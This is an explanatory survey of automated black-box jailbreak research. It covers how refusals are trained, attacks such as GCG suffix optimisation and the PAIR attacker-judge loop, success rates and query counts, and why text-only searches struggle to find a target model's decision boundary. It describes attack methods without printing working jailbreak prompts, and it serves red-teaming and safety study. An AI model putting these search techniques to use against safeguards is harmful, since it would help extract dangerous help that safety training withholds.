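# Black-box jailbreaks optimised by a language model, and why they often miss the target's decision boundary

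## Refusals, jailbreaks and what a black-box attacker can see

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers make a chat assistant by pre-training a model on a very large body of text, then training it to follow instructions, and then giving it safety training, which makes it decline certain requests, such as those for help with a crime or a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

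People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media. Since 2023 researchers have automated much of the work. In one family of methods, one language model (the attacker) writes and rewrites prompts until another (the target) answers. These attackers usually have black-box access, which means they can send prompts and see outputs but cannot inspect the target's weights (the numbers fixed in training) or its internal computations. Many of the outputs are refusals, and a refusal can look the same whether the prompt was close to working or far from it.

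### How a model learns to refuse

Models learn to refuse through training, in which people or other models rate their replies and developers adjust the weights to make highly rated replies more likely. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its ChatGPT models either to comply fully with a sensitive prompt or to refuse outright, depending on the prompt's apparent intent. To show the weakness of this approach, the paper gives two prompts that ask OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. One reads like an engineering exercise, the other a little more like a request for instructions. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. Only the wording, which an attacker controls, determined whether o3 answered.

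For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe-completion" training, which gives each reply the reward r = h × s. Here h measures helpfulness from 0 to 1, and s runs from 0 for a severe violation of the safety policy to 1 for full compliance. A severely unsafe reply therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. The model can still score well on a risky prompt by giving general information, or by refusing with reasons and suggesting an alternative. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in safety training and found that the new method gave safer replies to dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about equally safe replies to plainly malicious ones. The new method also makes it harder for an attacker to tell whether an attempt worked, because a reply can be long, courteous and on topic and still leave out everything the attacker wanted.

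*Minionese* (2026) summarises research that looks for refusal in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a prompt. An attacker who sees only text cannot observe these numbers. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the space of activations governs refusal. Removing it made models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of such directions. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

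### Jailbreaking as a search problem

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′. It sorts the results into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, where the model misunderstands P′ or answers some other question. The unclear cases matter because a rewritten prompt can get an answer only because its meaning has moved away from the attacker's original request, which is called intent drift.

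They also propose two reasons why safety training fails. First, its objective competes with others. The model has also learned to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, and an attacker can write a prompt so that refusing conflicts with both. Second, pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can read some inputs, such as unusual encodings, on which it never learned to refuse. Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Those models date from early 2023 and the figure is out of date, but the accompanying argument that scaling alone would not fix the problem has held up better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found almost no correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to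 attack (R² = 0.097).

Automated attacks treat the choice of P′ as a search. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, put the problem in one line, writing P for the prompt the attacker actually sends:

find P such that Judge(P, R) = 1, where R ~ q(P)

Here q(P) is the target's distribution over replies to P, and R is one reply drawn from it. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The judge is a classifier or another language model that returns 1 if it classifies the reply as a successful jailbreak and 0 if not.

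Since R is a random draw, the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), therefore define the goal as choosing P to maximise the probability that the judge accepts the reply. Experimenters often suppress the randomness, as Chao and colleagues did, by setting the target's temperature to zero, which makes it pick its most probable token at every step. Each prompt then either always works or always fails, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating it.

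The definitions differ on what the judge reads. Chao and colleagues show it the rewritten prompt and the reply. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, show it the original harmful request and the reply. They withhold the rewritten prompt because rewriting may have changed it too much to show what the attacker wanted. The second approach guards better against intent drift. Commercial systems often add a separate filter, or guardrail, that screens prompts or replies. For these systems, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the filter lets the exchange through and the judge finds the reply harmful.

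### What comes back from one query

The difficulty of the search depends on what the attacker sees after each attempt. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 papers, distinguishes three kinds of access: white-box; grey-box, where the attacker sees some limited signal, such as token probabilities; and black-box, where the attacker sees only inputs and outputs.

| Access | What the attacker sees | What one query yields |
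|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients (white-box) | Everything the model computes | An estimate, for each token of the prompt, of which replacements would make a chosen reply more likely |
| Token probabilities (grey-box) | The reply, with probabilities for some tokens | A number that can move while the reply is still a refusal |
| Text only (strict black-box) | The reply | One verdict from the judge, plus the wording of the reply |

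Suppose a rewrite raises the chance of a harmful answer from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. An attacker who can read the probability of a compliant opening may notice the improvement at once. An attacker who sees only text and tries each prompt once will almost certainly get two refusals. Even if that attacker sent the better prompt a hundred times, at a temperature above zero, there would be more than a one in three chance of getting only refusals. Xu and colleagues say that attacks using exposed probabilities search efficiently because those probabilities are informative.

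The meaning of "black-box" varies between papers. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for attackers with no access to parameters, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities) or hidden states. Xu and colleagues use it more loosely, classifying three attacks from their log-probability family as black-box with a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target. The difference matters because the result of a search that had a score to optimise is weak evidence of how the same search would perform without one.

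### Token-level and sentence-level attacks

Attacks also differ in what they change. A token-level attack alters individual tokens and usually produces a string no person would write. A sentence-level attack, which many papers call "prompt-level", rewrites whole sentences and stays in natural language.

The standard example of a token-level attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix, tuned to make the target open its reply by agreeing to the request, because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue. It does this by minimising the loss L = −log p(affirmative opening | request + suffix). At each step, GCG uses the gradient of L to shortlist tokens likely to lower the loss at each position in the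 suffix, tests a random batch of these substitutions and keeps the best one. Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which an attacker can't access through a commercial service that returns only text, or text with some probabilities. Zou and colleagues therefore tuned suffixes on open models and sent them to closed ones. They report success on up to 84% of requests against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on 2.1% against Claude. But when Chao and colleagues moved GCG suffixes from the open model Vicuna to a later version of GPT-4, only 4% worked.

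Sentence-level attacks need no gradient, since a language model can propose a new wording after reading a refusal. All six attacks that Xu and colleagues class as driven by a language model are sentence-level and black-box. But the same survey also lists black-box attacks that work at the token level, by shuffling or perturbing tokens blindly.

Chao and colleagues gave GCG 500 steps with 512 candidates each, about 256,000 queries for each harmful behaviour, and allowed their own sentence-level method, PAIR, at most 90. This comparison somewhat overstates PAIR's advantage. GCG runs its queries on a copy of the model that the attacker already holds, so their number matters less than it would on a commercial service, where queries cost money and may attract notice. But an attacker who has no copy can feasibly make 90 queries, and usually can't make 256,000.

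### Success rates and query counts

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which it gets a response the judge counts as harmful. Papers also report the query count, the number of prompts the attack sends to the target, as either a cap or an average. The average can mislead if it covers only successful attempts, as it does in Chao and colleagues' results for PAIR. PAIR averaged 13.7 queries against Claude-1 and 23.7 against GPT-4, even though it succeeded on only 3% of requests against Claude-1, compared with 48% against GPT-4. These averages leave out the requests on which PAIR used its whole query budget without success.

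The success rate is also hard to interpret. Hong and colleagues argue that it describes a whole configuration of target, attack settings, defence, test requests and judge, rather than the attack alone. In their tests, which covered 11 targets and 20 attacks, a low rate sometimes meant only that the target had failed to carry out a transformed request, which is not evidence of better safety. The judge can also be crude. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals.

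Attack success also depends on conditions in much newer models. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 proprietary models and found success rates from 2.19% to 64.91% when the attacker had a single turn, and from 7.89% to 88.30% over several turns. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% with a single turn to 11.16% with several, and the rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. Three Amazon models had lower rates over several turns than in a single turn. Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate was almost 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on.

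### Why developers and governments attack models

Developers run such attacks, and invite outsiders to run them, to find weaknesses before others do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacks the leading companies' systems by agreement with them. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of a team that does this work, describes finding, reporting and helping to fix attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters that monitor conversations. Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. By the time of its trends report, the institute had found at least one in every system it had tested, but finding them took more effort than before. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known weakness for one system, and more than seven hours and a new attack for another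 released six months later.

Tests also help developers decide what to fix first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Anthropic, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks of models' cybersecurity safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale scores each jailbreak from zero to three on how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The capability score counts most, because a jailbreak that unlocks nothing beyond what existing tools offer adds little danger.

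Outside testing also lets people compare companies. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on flagship models in July 2026, with requests about weapons of mass casualty and cyberattacks. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after trying 500 more combinations chosen by experts, which is a clear improvement on the models of 2023. However, they left out every method that revises its prompts in response to the target's output, so their results do not cover attacks in which a language model revises the prompts.

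## What the decision boundary of a refusing model is

Two refused prompts can read alike even though one was a word away from working and the other was nowhere near. To make this difference precise, write x for the prompt the attacker sends and define

c(x) = the probability that the judge labels the target's reply to x harmful

At any temperature above zero, the target draws its reply at random. The judge compares that reply with the attacker's original request, so an answer to some other question doesn't count. The value of c(x) is close to 0 for a plainly worded harmful request to a well-trained model and close to 1 for a reliable jailbreak. The decision boundary is the set of prompts at which c(x) crosses a threshold, here 1/2.

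The threshold of 1/2 is a convention. If c(x) is 0.05, an attacker who sends the prompt 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful reply, so a developer may prefer a much lower one.

At temperature zero, a prompt in theory either always works or always fails, so c(x) is either 0 or 1 and a query reveals only which side of the boundary the prompt is on. At higher temperatures, an attacker can estimate c(x) by repeating the prompt n times, with a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/n). Near the boundary, 100 repetitions give a standard error of about five percentage points. That is more queries than PAIR, the sentence-level attack described above, is allowed for a whole harmful behaviour.

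### How sharp the switch is

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) came close to measuring c(x) directly. It sent 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests got more than one kind of reply. Much of this variation was between refusals and partial answers. Counting partial answers as refusals lowered the average share of requests with mixed replies from 24.9% to 11.4%.

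Most requests lie in a flat region where c(x) is close to 0 and repeating the request changes nothing. Of the 3,504 request-model pairs, 454 produced full compliance at least once, and for half of these an attacker could expect it within about two queries. *Furina* (2026) likewise reports that the probability of compliance passes through intermediate values between stable refusal and frequent unsafe answers.

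Larsen found that 5% to 12% of requests flipped between seeds even at temperature zero. One likely cause is rounding in the graphics processors, which can change the text of a reply. The judge also contributed. For one model, 154 requests each got five identical replies, but the judge gave mixed labels to the replies for nine of those requests. The attacker's one bit is therefore slightly noisy. Larsen's models were small and his requests were direct, so his figures may not hold for large commercial models or for prompts an attacker has already rewritten.

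### Boundary attacks on image classifiers

Searching along a boundary comes from work on image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. A decision-based attack uses only the final label and aims to change it while altering the picture as little as possible. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from a picture that the model already labels differently from the original. This can be random noise, or a photograph of something else if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The attack then repeatedly takes a small random step sideways, followed by a slight move towards the original picture, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. It adjusts the step size so that about half of the sideways steps succeed, as expected if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. The final pictures were about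 as close to the originals as those from attacks that used the model's gradients.

The Boundary Attack needs many queries because it learns little from the steps it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those failures as well. They define a score S(x), the highest probability the model gives to any wrong label minus the probability it gives to the original one. The boundary is the set of pictures with S(x) = 0. The attacker cannot see S(x), only its sign φ(x), which is +1 for a wrong label and −1 for the original. Each round of the attack has three steps:

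1. Blend the current wrongly labelled picture with the original, and use binary search to find a blend very close to the boundary.
2. Add B small random changes u₁ … u_B, each scaled by a small number δ, and record the sign after each. The average of φ(x + δu_b)·u_b estimates the direction in which S(x) rises fastest.
3. Move in that direction, then return to step 1.

Step 2 works only close to the boundary. If every random change gets the same label, the result is an average of random directions, which contains no information about where the boundary is. An attacker whose prompts are all refused has the same problem.

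These methods assume that the classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, showed how much depends on this. When they randomly changed 5% of the answers on a test with handwritten digits, the change that HopSkipJump needed to make to a picture more than tripled, from 0.006 to 0.022 on their scale. One wrong answer during the binary search can send the attack to the wrong place. Their own version models the probability of the original label along the line between two pictures as an S-shaped curve:

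p(t) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·σ(s(t − z))

In this formula, t is the position on the line, z is the border, at the centre of the curve, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, s is the steepness of the curve and ε is a background rate of random errors. As s grows, the curve approaches the step function of a deterministic classifier. The attack estimates z, s and ε as it runs and can use the estimates to set the number of queries at each point. It stayed accurate at the noise levels where HopSkipJump failed. A language model that samples its replies is a random classifier of this kind, so the curve is a reasonable picture of how c(x) might change along a path of prompts, if such a path existed.

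### What text lacks

Most of the steps above have no counterpart in text. An image attacker can easily find a starting point on the far side of the boundary, because any wrongly labelled picture will do, and then work on making the change less visible. In a jailbreak attack, the target will answer a harmless prompt, but the judge won't count that answer as a success, so a prompt on the far side is already a jailbreak. The attacker therefore has to start from a refusal and may never see a success.

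Binary search also fails, because the midpoint between two sentences is usually not readable text, whereas the midpoint between two images is another image. The smallest possible change to a text replaces, adds or deletes one token, and even that can move a prompt well past the boundary. HopSkipJump's guarantees also require the slope of S(x) to change gradually, and a function defined on separate strings has no slope.

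Researchers also don't agree on how to measure the distance between two prompts. For pictures, they can add up the squared differences between pixels. For text, counting changed characters and comparing meanings can give opposite answers. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) built 256 pairs of prompts in which a minimal change of words turns a harmful request into a harmless one, so the two prompts are close by character count but ask for different things. Conversely, two paraphrases of the same request may share hardly any words. An image attacker can assume that a small enough change doesn't alter the picture's content, but a jailbreak attacker has to check after every rewrite that the prompt still asks for the same thing.

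### How often a rewording flips a refusal

Even without an agreed way to measure distance, researchers can reword a refused prompt in various ways and count how often the reply changes. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, using about 65 refused requests for each model and 25 variations of each request. Some variations gave the model a role, for example, and others asked for more or less detail. Heverin classified the replies by hand.

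GPT-4o gave a partial or full answer to 4.4% of the variations, and GPT-4.1 to 5.3%. GPT-4o answered at least one of the 25 variations for 27.7% of the original requests, and GPT-4.1 did so for 31.8%. If every variation had had the same independent 5.3% chance of being answered, GPT-4.1 would have answered at least one variation for about 74% of the requests. The answered variations therefore cluster around a minority of requests, and most refused requests had none.

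The content of a request affected refusal more than its wording did. GPT-4o failed to refuse 16% of the variations requesting the text of ransomware notes, and GPT-4.1 failed to refuse 24%, but both models refused every request for malware code. The type of rewording had only a weak effect. Some variations asked for a high-level or less practical description, which is a milder request, so an answer to one does not show that the model would answer the original. Each variation also ran only once, so some of the changes from refusing to answering may come from random sampling rather than from wording.

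Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied the boundary using about 10,000 harmless prompts that sound risky. They grouped the prompts into clusters of paraphrases and ran each prompt at temperature zero. For every refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had answered, and scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and its answered neighbours. Their "confusion rate" is the share of refusals that score above a set threshold, not a count of flips between refusing and answering. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused harmless prompts about equally often, but their confusion rates differed sharply, and Qwen 3's was close to zero. A model's refusal rate is thus a poor guide to how irregular its boundary is. In a closer analysis of Mistral 7B, refusals of risky-sounding prompts were more consistent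 than refusals of mild ones.

### How prompts separate inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the boundary in its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from normal ones using the hidden state at each prompt's last token. They tested every layer of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than guessing, but after the first few layers they were right more than 95% of the time. The classifiers did about as well on base models, which have had no safety training. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to recognise harmful requests in pre-training, and that safety training then links this recognition to refusal.

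The classifiers could tell jailbreak prompts from normal ones. When Zhou and colleagues trained them to distinguish normal, harmful and jailbreak prompts, accuracy by the sixth layer was between 97% and 99.8% in every chat model. This fits the finding, mentioned earlier, that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. But the harmful prompts came from published test sets, the normal ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the jailbreaks from three automated methods, so the classifiers may partly have learned to recognise the style of each source.

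Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by building matched pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording. When they plotted the hidden states of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B in two dimensions, harmful and harmless prompts were separated in the safety-trained versions but mixed in the versions without safety training. This seems to contradict the result for base models, though a two-dimensional plot can hide a separation that a classifier would find. The evidence that safety-trained models make the distinction is therefore stronger than the evidence that it predates safety training.

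Yu and colleagues describe refusal as an internal classifier with its own boundary, and two of their observations help explain why a text-only search is hard. Some altered prompts moved towards the harmless group but not far enough to get an answer, so an attacker could not see the progress in the reply. Other prompts crossed the boundary, but the model answered the harmless material in them instead of the harmful request, so they avoided refusal without meeting the judge's other requirements.

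Different jailbreaks also seem to move the hidden state in related ways. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) tested 25 types of jailbreak with 352 harmful prompts on four open chat models. For each effective type, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the average difference in activations between a request with the jailbreak and the same request without it. The vectors mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran also blocked other types. Whichever type supplied the vector, on average at most 14% of previously successful jailbreaks still worked, compared with 57% to 71% when a random vector of the same size was subtracted.

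Ball and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks work by lowering a model's internal measure of how harmful a request is. Effective jailbreaks did lower it in most of the models, but a bigger drop did not clearly mean a higher success rate, so the measure is not a reliable substitute for c(x), even for someone who can read it. Attackers with text-only access can at most use an open model's activations to guide their rewriting.

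### Small steps in embedding space

A model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, before it processes the prompt. Unlike text, embeddings can change by arbitrarily small amounts. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) ask whether a small change to a harmful prompt's embeddings can push the model towards answering while it still reads the request as harmful. They call such changes refusal-escape directions.

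The definition uses three quantities. Y is a direction in the model's final hidden state that leads from refusing to answering. J is the Jacobian, a table of how each small change to the input embeddings X affects that final state. U(X) is the set of input changes that affect how harmful the request appears to the model. Multiplying Y by the transpose of J gives the input change that pushes hardest towards an answer, and the refusal-escape direction R is what remains after removing the part that lies in U(X):

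R = JᵀY − (the part of JᵀY in U(X))

If R is zero, then to a first approximation no small change that preserves the harmful reading can shift the model towards answering. If R is not zero, such a change exists.

Chen, Liu and Cao prove that R is an exact sum of contributions from the model's components. They also prove that, under certain conditions, no setting of the weights can make R exactly zero for harmful prompts and preserve the intended behaviour on harmless ones. The proof treats the model's computation as an analytic function, which means that its values in one small region determine its values throughout the connected area around it. The way the model's layers cancel R on harmful prompts therefore determines what they do on nearby harmless prompts, which conflicts with useful behaviour unless the two requirements happen to coincide. The theorem covers only exact cancellation, so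 a model could still make R too small for any attacker to use.

To test the account, Chen, Liu and Cao collected 100 pairs of a refused prompt and a successful jailbreak for each combination of five open models and five attacks. They moved in a straight line through embedding space from the refused prompt to the jailbreak. In many cases a judge model accepted the output within the first 5% of the way, which suggests that the boundary can lie very close to a refused prompt. But the points along the line don't correspond to any text that someone could send. The measurements of R are weaker evidence than the theorem. The experiment defines U(X) so that R is zero for the original prompt, and R appears only after the researchers add empty placeholder tokens. They report that R accounts for nearly all of the movement towards answering, but U(X) has one dimension in this experiment and the embedding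 space has many thousands, so removing the U(X) component would usually leave most of any direction intact.

In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use embedding space to distinguish how well a prompt works from how close it is to a change in the model's behaviour. Attack papers often treat these as one property. They score each point in embedding space by how much more probable it makes compliant openings than refusals, minus a penalty for moving away from the original prompt. They then run two searches. The high-value search looks for high-scoring points where the score changes slowly. The sensitivity search also rewards a high score, but adds a bonus for a large gradient, which means the score changes quickly.

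To compare the results, they nudged each point by set distances and counted how often the judge's verdict flipped between safe and unsafe. The table gives these flip rates for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on two sets of prompts, JailBound's own and the earlier S-Eval.

| Prompts and search | Nudge of 0.05 | Nudge of 0.40 | Nudge of 3.20 | Nudge of 6.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailBound's prompts, high-value search | 10.7% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
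| JailBound's prompts, sensitivity search | 14.3% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 39.3% |
| S-Eval's prompts, high-value search | 7.1% | 17.9% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| S-Eval's prompts, sensitivity search | 21.4% | 25.0% | 41.1% | 46.4% |

Points from the sensitivity search flipped more often than the high-value points at all eight distances that Wu and colleagues tried, but they made weaker attacks. On JailBound's prompts, the sensitivity search's points succeeded 58.0% of the time, against 64.5% for the high-value points. A search that maximises attack success tends to end up where small changes make little difference, so it shows little about where the model switches. The high-value search's advantage did not carry over to other models. Wu and colleagues tried the resulting prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where those from the sensitivity search worked 25.5% of the time and those from the high-value search 16.1%.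 They found the same order for every other model they tested this way, and do not know why.

Wu and colleagues warn that their sensitivity score does not measure distance to the boundary, since a score can change quickly far from any switch in behaviour. The nudges are also changes to embeddings, not paraphrases. Turning the optimised points back into text lowered the success rate by 6.9 percentage points on average, from 37.1% to 30.3%. The flip rates therefore describe the model's behaviour around points in embedding space, and an attacker who rewrites sentences may see quite different rates.

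### The model's refusals and the filter's

Everything so far concerns the model's own refusals. The safety filters that many deployed systems add are classifiers with boundaries of their own. For a system with such a classifier, the relevant probability is

c_system(x) = the probability that the judge labels the reply harmful and the classifier lets it through

c_system(x) can never be higher than c(x). If the classifier always blocks a prompt, c_system(x) is zero even where the model alone would answer every time. An attacker who gets a generic refusal may not know whether the model or the classifier produced it, and so may not know which of them to adapt the prompt to. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their attacks worked less well on closed commercial models than on many open ones, but could not tell how much of the difference came from filters and how much from the models.

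### One boundary or many

Each harmful request has its own boundary, because the judge compares each reply with a particular request. An attacker can learn about one boundary by probing another only if the two are similar enough.

In hidden-state studies, a vector taken from one type of jailbreak can block others, and removing a single direction can switch off refusal across many requests. But *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that different kinds of refusal share a core of internal features and that each kind also has features of its own. Pushing a model along different directions produced the same rate of refusal but in different styles, so the refusal rate alone is not enough to identify which internal features produced the refusals.

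Behaviour varies much more by topic. In Larsen's tests, 89% of the copyright-related requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies were of the same kind. None of the self-harm requests were unstable, but there were only 15. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. Heverin's contrast between ransomware notes and malware code shows a similar split within a single field. Larsen also found that requests of several sentences were somewhat less stable and those with openly harmful words somewhat more stable.

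The evidence fits a shared internal mechanism in which both the point where the model switches from complying to refusing and the sharpness of that switch depend on the request. An attacker who finds that a model refuses requests for song lyrics inconsistently learns little about how it treats requests for malware. For some requests, the model may have shown no inconsistency in the tests, and a search that starts from one of them has no nearby change between refusal and compliance to follow.

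## How a language model searches for a jailbreak

A text-only attacker has no gradient to follow and can't test a midpoint between two sentences, so it usually relies on a language model to propose new candidate prompts. The same method works on ordinary optimisation problems, where its strengths and limits are easier to see.

### Optimisation by prompting

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, introduced optimisation by prompting, or OPRO. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, and a program then repeats three steps:

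1. Give the language model the description and a list of the 20 best solutions so far, each with its score.
2. Ask the model for eight new solutions that score higher.
3. Score the new solutions, add them to the list and return to step 1.

The model's weights never change, so the list is the only record of what the search has found. Yang and colleagues sort the list from worst to best, which worked better than the reverse or a random order, perhaps because the end of a prompt influences models more. They ask for several solutions at a time so that a few bad ones are less likely to lead the search in the wrong direction.

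In one test, the model had to find the slope and intercept of a line using only past guesses and their errors. After the error fell as the guesses moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to propose (8, 4). Inferring a direction from the differences between scores is a crude substitute for a gradient, and it works only if the scores differ.

The method did worse on larger problems. When Yang and colleagues asked for the shortest route through ten cities, every model found it in all five test cases. With 50 cities, none found it. GPT-4's routes were on average 11% longer than the shortest, and GPT-3.5's were more than twice as long as the shortest. The search also got stuck when the score rose and fell too irregularly for the model to infer which direction would improve it.

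A prompt's score can change irregularly with its wording. Yang and colleagues used their method, OPRO, mainly to find an instruction that helps a model solve school maths problems. The instruction "Let's think step by step" gave 71.8% accuracy and "Let's solve the problem together" gave 60.5%, but a sentence combining the two gave only 49.4%. OPRO still found an instruction that reached 80.2%. Scoring each instruction by its accuracy on roughly 260 problems helped, because a slightly better instruction usually got a slightly better score. An attacker with one harmful request and a yes-or-no judge doesn't get these gradual scores.

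The model that proposes solutions also has to be capable enough. *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) repeated the maths experiment with smaller models, each of which both wrote the instructions and solved the problems. It compared OPRO's best instruction with two simple prompts that need no search.

| Model | "Let's think step by step" | The same, with two worked examples | OPRO |
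|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 24.3% | 24.9% | 29.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.5% | 38.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama-2 13B | 32.8% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 39.4% | 48.7% | 28.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 71.3% | 69.7% | 76.9% |

For three of the four smaller models, the search did worse than a stock phrase. The result also depended heavily on how a person had worded the task for the optimiser. Across four wordings, Llama-2 13B reached final accuracies between 10.4% and 31.2%. These models are from 2023, and a model of the same size today would probably do better.

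### PAIR

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is Chao and colleagues' version of the loop for jailbreaks. It has four steps:

1. Propose. The attacker model reads its instructions, the harmful request and the history of its earlier attempts. It writes a short assessment of what to improve, followed by a new prompt.
2. Query. The program sends the new prompt to the target. The target sees none of the earlier attempts, so it treats each prompt as the start of a conversation.
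3. Judge. A classifier reads the prompt and the reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. Return the failure. After a 0, the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's history and goes back to step 1. After a 1, it stops.

PAIR's score is much coarser than OPRO's, but PAIR also gives the attacker model the full text of each reply, which OPRO leaves out. If a refusal includes a reason, the attacker model can try to address it.

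The table shows a hypothetical run of three queries. G is the harmful request, P₁ to P₃ are the attacker's prompts, and R₁ to R₃ are the target's replies.

| Query | What the attacker model reads | What the target reads | What the target returns | What the judge returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | P₁ | R₁, a short refusal | 0 |
| 2 | G, P₁, R₁, 0 | P₂ | R₂, a refusal that gives a reason | 0 |
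| 3 | G, P₁, R₁, 0, P₂, R₂, 0 | P₃ | R₃, a full answer to a milder question | 0 |

The three replies are quite different but get the same score, so the attacker model has to interpret their wording to tell them apart. R₃ may suggest that the target will discuss the subject, or only that P₃ no longer asks for what G asked for.

By default, PAIR would stop this sequence here. Chao and colleagues run 30 such sequences, which they call streams, of at most three queries each. The streams share nothing, so a useful refusal in one doesn't help the other 29. Of the 90 queries allowed, 30 are first attempts written without feedback from the target, and the other 60 follow one or two failures. Chao and colleagues chose these settings after trying streams of up to 12 queries and finding that the first or second query was the most likely to succeed. In streams of more than 50 queries, the attacker model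 got stuck repeating itself. PAIR is therefore closer to many short, separate attempts than to a long search that steadily improves one prompt.

Chao and colleagues tested PAIR on 100 harmful behaviours, with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as the attacker. They could run GCG only on the two open targets.

| Target | PAIR's success rate | PAIR's queries per success | GCG's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
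| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10.0 | 56% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 | – |
| Llama-2 7B | 4% | 56.0 | 2% |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 | – |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | – |

On Vicuna, PAIR took 34 seconds and cost about three cents per behaviour, whereas GCG made roughly 256,000 queries and took nearly two hours on a specialised processor. With the same budget, PAIR worked on most requests to Vicuna but on none to Claude 2, a difference Chao and colleagues attribute to Claude 2's more extensive safety training.

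The choice of attacker model had a smaller effect. Against Vicuna, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of behaviours, Vicuna itself on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. Chao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5's safety training made it a worse attacker, and that open models are easier to keep to the required output format.

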